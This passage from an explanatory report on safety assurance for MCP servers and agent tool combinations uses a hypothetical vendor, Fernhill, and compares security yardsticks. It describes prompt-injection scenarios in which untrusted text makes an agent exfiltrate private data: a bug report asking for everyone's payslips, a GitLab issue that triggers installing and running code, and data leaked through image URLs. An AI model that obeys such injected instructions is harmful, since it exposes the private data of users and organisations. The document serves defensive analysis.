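2. The host reads the label and records that the session now contains outside text.
3. From then on, the host blocks every tool that could send data out.

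Fernhill can supply evidence for the first step, but the customer needs its own evidence for the other two. Engineers call this arrangement an assume-guarantee contract, in which a supplier guarantees a property of its component as long as certain assumptions about the surroundings hold. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) gives the example of a pressure sensor whose maker knows it performs less well at very low temperatures. A customer who reads this in the contract can tell whether the sensor suits a cold store.

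The supplier's guarantee has to cover the assumptions in the customer's argument. If Fernhill labels only text and the agent also reads screenshots, an instruction inside a picture could get past the second step. The customer's argument would then fail even though Fernhill's claim was true.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives formal support for the third step. It proves that it is enough to permanently revoke the tools an injection could use, provided this happens when the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof holds however the model behaves, but only for injections that each cause a single call on a schedule fixed in advance. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call, such as `search_issues`, whose reply depends on the query. The result therefore supports the customer's rule but doesn't prove that this agent is safe.

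Fernhill can't write this safety case for its customers. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, a 2026 paper, proposes a method for combining evidence about agents in which evidence from one deployment doesn't count towards another. That restriction makes sense here, because a successful trial in a host that enforces the labels isn't evidence about a host that discards them.

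### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) three capabilities that together make it easy to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls some of the content can tell the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them.

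One server can have all three. A mail server holds private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies. But two servers can also supply the three capabilities between them. Suppose a company uses Fernhill in read-only mode for its public projects, along with a payroll server from another vendor:

| | Fernhill, read-only | Payroll server | Both in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | No, the issues are public | Yes, salaries and payslips | Yes |
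| Untrusted content | Yes, strangers' bug reports | No, only payroll staff enter text | Yes |
| Way to send data out | No | Yes, it can email a payslip to any address | Yes |

An agent connected only to Fernhill can receive instructions from a stranger but has no access to private data, while one connected only to the payroll server never reads a stranger's text. If both servers are connected, an attacker can write a bug report that tells the agent to email them everyone's payslips, supposedly to help reproduce a fault.

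Neither vendor broke a promise in this attack. Fernhill labelled the report correctly, and the payroll server carried out a valid request from an authorised user's agent. Fernhill couldn't have tested for the attack, because it doesn't know which other servers its customers use. A user with 20 servers has 190 possible pairs. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore describe risk as a property of the session, not of any single server.

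The host can also supply a missing capability. If it automatically loads images from web addresses that the model writes, an attacker can get the model to put private data in such an address. Fernhill's read-only server would then be part of a dangerous combination once the agent could read anything private.

Checking servers one at a time misses most of these combinations. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found 370 with at least one tool that could serve in such an attack. Nearly all of the 370 had only one of the three capabilities, and two had all three. The researchers then built ten combinations of tools and completed the attack with nine of them, though not on every attempt.

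Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, searched 13,598 agent skills that had each passed a marketplace's review and found 612 dangerous chains of skills. In one, an agent used a skill to read public issues on the code-hosting service GitLab, and an instruction in an issue made it use a second skill to install and run a project. Such attacks succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across nine pairings of agent software and model.

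*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined all 211,575 pairs of 651 skills that had each passed a safety check. A scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs, but manual review of a sample suggests that only about 4% were a real risk. A combination of tools makes an attack possible, but the model still has to comply. Given the same harmful request, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to carry it out and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest with no skills installed.

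Willison goes a little too far in concluding that vendors can do nothing to protect users who mix tools, and that users must avoid the trifecta entirely. A vendor can offer a read-only mode, which removes one way to send data out, although only about 17% of users of GitHub's server turn it on. A host can also allow all three capabilities in one session if it withdraws the outgoing tools once the agent reads outside text. But the host has to enforce that rule, so neither vendor can promise that the combination is safe.

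### What CoSAI, OWASP and SOC 2 ask for

Three existing yardsticks cover parts of Fernhill's statement. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Anthropic, Google and IBM. The MCP Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists ten major risks and was still in beta in November 2026. SOC 2 is a general audit in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls.

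| Fernhill's claim | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Signatures; servers run by the service's own provider | Failure to verify identities | Names the audited company |
| Release integrity | Signatures and a list of components for all server code | Tampering with dependencies | Controls over software changes |
| Definition changes | Deployers re-certify servers regularly | Tool poisoning | Communication of important changes, not of each definition |
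| Side effects | One clear purpose and explicit limits for each tool | Permissions that grow over time | Usually no tool-by-tool check |
| Token handling | Short-lived tokens; no forwarding | Exposed or long-lived tokens | Access controls, if the audit includes the server |
| Origin labels | Hosts treat all server output as untrusted | Prompt injection | Not covered |
| Incident reports | Logs for investigating incidents | Missing logs | Incident procedures; any deadline is the company's own |

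CoSAI's guide is the closest match, but it sets no notice period for changed definitions and no deadline for reporting incidents. Some of its requirements are also too burdensome for many deployers. For example, its instruction to run both servers and clients in protected hardware makes little sense for a service that provides public weather forecasts.

Fernhill's statement also doesn't mention keeping customers' data apart. CoSAI asks for strong separation on shared servers and cites a flaw in Asana's MCP server that affected up to 1,000 organisations in May 2025. Fernhill should add a claim about separation, with tests that try to reach one customer's issues from another customer's account.

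OWASP's list of ten risks helps a vendor notice a missing topic, but checking off all ten doesn't prove much. Microsoft has compared its Agent Governance software with the list. It usefully acknowledges that token handling is only partly covered, and tells organisations to arrange their own compliance assessments. But for each risk marked "covered", it names a component that deals with the risk and gives no evidence of how well that component works.

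A SOC 2 report is useful because an outside auditor has examined records that customers can't see. A Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The report lists controls that customers must supply themselves, much like the last column of Fernhill's statement. However, the vendor chooses which systems the audit covers, so a valid report can leave out its new MCP server. Even an audit that covers the server doesn't show whether text in a bug report can steer an agent.

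General AI standards don't fill these gaps. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) finds that neither the US government's AI risk framework, NIST AI RMF, nor the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers MCP threats in detail.

### Who pays for the evidence?

Suppose an audit costs $30,000 a year. A vendor with 3,000 paying customers could cover this by charging each of them $10 more a year, but a free server's developer would have to pay the full amount. If every directory required an audit, most free servers would disappear from them, including many that are safe.

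It would be better to set tiers by what a server can reach, regardless of who wrote it. At the lowest tier, the author of a weather server could prove control of a domain, publish the complete tool definitions and a lock file, and give an address for reporting security flaws. This takes a few hours and costs almost nothing. The author shouldn't have to promise a response within 48 hours, because one person with a day job can't reliably do that.

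The middle tier would suit local servers that handle private files. A directory or build service could build the software from public source code and sign the result, as Docker already does for its catalogue. The author wouldn't need to run a secure build system. Users could check which code went into the package, but they would have to trust the build service. Remote servers that hold many customers' private data would belong in the top tier, with an independent audit.

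Directories could also test what each server's tools can do. Kumar and colleagues consider manual security audits of the whole ecosystem infeasible, but a narrower check is much cheaper. Zhao and colleagues needed about 11 minutes of computer time and nine and a half minutes of manual work per server to identify tools with any of the three dangerous capabilities. At that rate, one pass through the official registry would take:

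23,700 × 9.5 ÷ 60 ≈ 3,750 hours, or about two years of work for one person.

A large AI company could easily afford this. The estimate is probably low for remote servers, because the study covered packages that start with a single command, while testing a remote server often requires an account. The check also doesn't find flaws in the code. But a host could combine the results for all connected servers and warn the user when a new one completes the trifecta, which no vendor can do.

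Whoever pays, a server's tier should lapse when its evidence expires, so a check of Fernhill's image 3.2 wouldn't count for the next release.
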